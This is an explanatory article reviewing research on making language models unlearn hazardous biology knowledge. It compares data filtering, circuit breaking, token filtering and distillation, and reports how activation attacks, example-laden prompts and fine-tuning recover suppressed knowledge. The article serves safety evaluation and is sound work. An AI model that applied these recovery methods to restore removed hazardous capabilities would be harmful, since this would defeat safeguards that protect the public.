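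One attack did work surprisingly well on the filtered models, but only on the multiple-choice test, not on the cloze test. The researchers searched for changes to the activations that made a model answer 32 practice questions correctly, then applied the same changes to other questions. They suspect that this made the model better at exploiting the multiple-choice format. Higher multiple-choice accuracy after an attack is therefore not always a sign of hidden knowledge.

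### Why the lower score went with the less durable change

A possible explanation comes from an open-book test of 1,000 multiple-choice questions, which Claude 3.7 Sonnet wrote from the abstracts of papers in the forget set. When the prompt included the abstract with the answer, the filtered models did well, but filtered models with added circuit breaking were less likely to answer correctly. Circuit breaking must have stopped these models from using the answer, because ignorance can't explain errors when the answer is in the prompt.

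The same obstruction would lower scores on the ordinary test. A model trained only on cookbooks can still rule out cornflour and baking soda in the question about curd. A model trained on every article about cheese-making, but whose activations are scrambled whenever a question concerns cheese, can use neither its knowledge nor the hints in the options. The second model will score closer to 25%, even though only it has the hazardous knowledge.

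This would also make the change easier to undo, because fine-tuning would only have to stop the scrambling for the model to use its facts again. A filtered model lacks those facts, so fine-tuning must teach them from scratch. O'Brien and colleagues did not test this explanation by examining the models' internals, but it fits both the open-book results and the rapid failure of circuit breaking after training on Wikipedia.

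A low score does not by itself make a change fragile. When the researchers added circuit breaking to filtered models, the combination resisted their attacks best overall. It withstood prompts containing 16 example questions with answers, where filtering alone had done worse than circuit breaking alone. The knowledge was largely absent from these models before circuit breaking scrambled anything, so undoing the scrambling would restore little of it. But no model withstood fine-tuning followed by a prompt that contained the answer.

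### How close the filtered models are to retrained ones

Filtering mistakes could have made the filtered models' scores too high or too low. The blocklist caught 98% of the hazardous documents in a labelled test set, but nearly all of those were scientific papers or rewritten versions of them. It may have missed the same facts in other kinds of text, which would leave the scores too high. If missed documents explained most of the remaining accuracy, stricter filtering should have lowered it further. Across four combinations of filters, the robust scores ranged from 34.0% to 36.8%. The strictest combination scored 35.4%, slightly higher than the weak filter's 34.0%.

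The filters also removed harmless biology text. The blocklist includes ordinary terms such as "bioinformatics" and "coronaviruses". In a test that included typical web pages, only 44% of the documents the blocklist flagged were hazardous. If the filters had removed only hazardous documents, the model would have learned more general biology and might have scored higher.

The replacement documents may have had the opposite effect. The weakly filtered model got extra documents close to the hazardous topic, which a strictly retrained model would not. The score on LAMBADA, a test of predicting the last word of a passage, also rose with the weak filter, from 47% to 54%, although that skill is unrelated to biology. Either the change in training text helped or training runs vary this much by chance. The researchers report only one model for each filter, so their results don't show which explanation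 is right.

*Unlearning as Distribution Restoration* (2026) measured this kind of variation. The researchers taught language models a set of facts, built reference models that had never seen the facts to be forgotten, and then built the references again. At the 90th percentile, rebuilding changed the result for a single fact by 0.93 nats, or a factor of about 2.5 in probability. An average over 1,273 questions should vary much less, but a difference of one or two points from a data-filtered model is still not evidence that unlearning failed.

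O'Brien and colleagues also considered whether the filters had removed exam practice as well as knowledge. They fine-tuned the unfiltered model and the weakly filtered one on almost 99,000 multiple-choice examples, after screening the examples with the blocklist. Robust accuracy rose from 43.6% to 45.6% in the unfiltered model and from 33.9% to 35.8% in the filtered one. The gap hardly changed, so unfamiliarity with the format does not explain it.

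Another experiment shows that biology scores can rise without any gain in accurate knowledge. The researchers rewrote the hazardous papers with deliberate errors and fine-tuned models pretrained on filtered data on them, hoping to make the models harder to attack, but the models' scores often rose. Since false statements can't directly teach the right answers, the researchers suspect that exposure to biological language helped the models exploit hints in the questions.

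The most serious limitation is the models' small size. The unfiltered model's 53% is well below the 72% that Llama 3.1 8B scores on the same questions, and larger models do better still. A stronger model trained without the hazardous text could probably infer more from general biology and from the answer options. Llama 3.3 70B's 55% from the options alone may depend partly on hazardous knowledge, because nobody filtered its training data to remove that knowledge. Even so, the retrained level for a model of that size could be well above 41%.

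*Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) lists two unanswered questions: whether models can learn dangerous capabilities from harmless data, and whether larger models, which learn more from each example, need more extensive filtering. If a model retrained without the hazardous text infers hazardous facts from the permitted documents, its accuracy on the forgotten data will rise, and it will also be more dangerous. Matching that accuracy would then show that an unlearned model is free of the forget set's influence, but not that it is safe.

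Commercial models don't yet provide a reference accuracy at larger scale. O'Brien and colleagues note that several leading companies mention filtering harmful text but don't say precisely what they removed or how they tested the result. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes filters for sexual content and personal data, and leaves more tailored filtering for individual harms to future work. To measure a retrained level, a developer would also have to train an otherwise identical model without the filter.

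### A medical experiment in which filtered models scored near chance

Rathi and Radford (2026) found in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* that models trained with data filtering can score near chance on multiple-choice tests. They used medicine as a harmless substitute for dangerous knowledge and trained models with 61 million to 1.8 billion parameters. For some models, they removed whole medical documents from the training data. For others, they removed only the medical tokens or stopped the model from learning to predict them.

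Filtering by token rather than by document changes what a model can learn from the retain set. If the forgotten topic were cheese-making, a document filter would keep a cookbook that mentions rennet once, and the model might learn the answer to a question about curd from it. A token filter could hide that word and keep the rest of the recipe. As a real example of learning from such fragments, Rathi and Radford cite GPT-2, which picked up some basic French from occasional French phrases in English documents.

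Rathi and Radford's largest filtered models scored around chance on two medical exams, with no noticeable loss on other subjects. These results may differ from the WMDP results because the exams were different, because the models were smaller and may have been less able to use hints, or because the filtering was more thorough. The experiment can't separate these explanations, but it shows that a model that never learned the material can score near 25%. A developer therefore can't attribute such a score to suppression just because O'Brien and colleagues' models scored higher on a different exam.

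Models with similar multiple-choice scores also differed in what they could write. When the researchers asked common health questions without answer options, the token-filtered model's answers were about ten times less likely to be correct than the unfiltered model's, while document filtering had a milder effect. Once a model's score is near chance, a multiple-choice test can hardly detect further loss of knowledge.

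Filtering had a larger effect on larger models. For the largest model, training on unfiltered text would have reached the same loss on medical articles as token filtering with about 1/7,000 of the computation, and the same loss as document filtering with about 1/30. This is some evidence against the worry that larger models will infer what the filter removed. But the largest model had only 1.8 billion parameters, and loss on medical text is not the same as exam accuracy. Token filtering was also ten times more robust to hostile fine-tuning than a leading unlearning method, which agrees with the comparison with circuit breaking.

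Both experiments concern knowledge. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), filtering seems to work better for broad areas of knowledge than for narrower behaviours. O'Brien and colleagues suspect this is because a model needs precise facts to explain virology but not to write something insulting. A data-filtered model may therefore be a poor reference for a developer who wants to remove a behaviour.

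### Distilling an unlearned model into a new one

Distillation can also produce a model that lacks the knowledge, without pretraining on filtered text. *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning* starts with an ordinary model and suppresses a capability with RMU or one of two other unlearning methods. It then trains a new model with random weights, the student, to imitate the unlearned model's outputs. If those outputs no longer reveal the capability, the student has nothing to learn it from, even though the capability may still be in the unlearned model's weights.

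The researchers tested this on language and arithmetic, for example by making a model forget Korean but keep English. They distilled the teacher on the same text that the original model had trained on, including the Korean, and compared the student with a data-filtered model as the "gold standard". According to Rathi and Radford, the result shows that such a student can match a model trained only on harmless data. However, O'Brien and colleagues point out that the models were small, with at most 500 million parameters, and that the fine-tuning attacks lasted at most 500 steps. Distillation also took as many training updates as pretraining, so although it avoids the need to filter the pretraining text, it still requires training a new model.

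Random starting weights are important here. *Can Native Safety Travel?* (2026) instead uses one of O'Brien and colleagues' models as the teacher and Zephyr-7B as the student. Zephyr's weights already contain the hazardous knowledge, so it might learn to imitate the teacher's outputs while that knowledge stays in place. The paper tests for this by fine-tuning both the student and the RMU model from Li and colleagues on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, and tracking their accuracy on WMDP's cloze questions. A clear rise would suggest that the knowledge had remained in the weights.

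A student that starts from random weights can also inherit over-forgetting. If its teacher scores 31% on a test where a data-filtered model would score 41%, the student will probably score about 31% too, because it is trained to copy the teacher's outputs. Both would then be about ten points below the retrained level, even though the teacher still has the knowledge and the student never acquired it.
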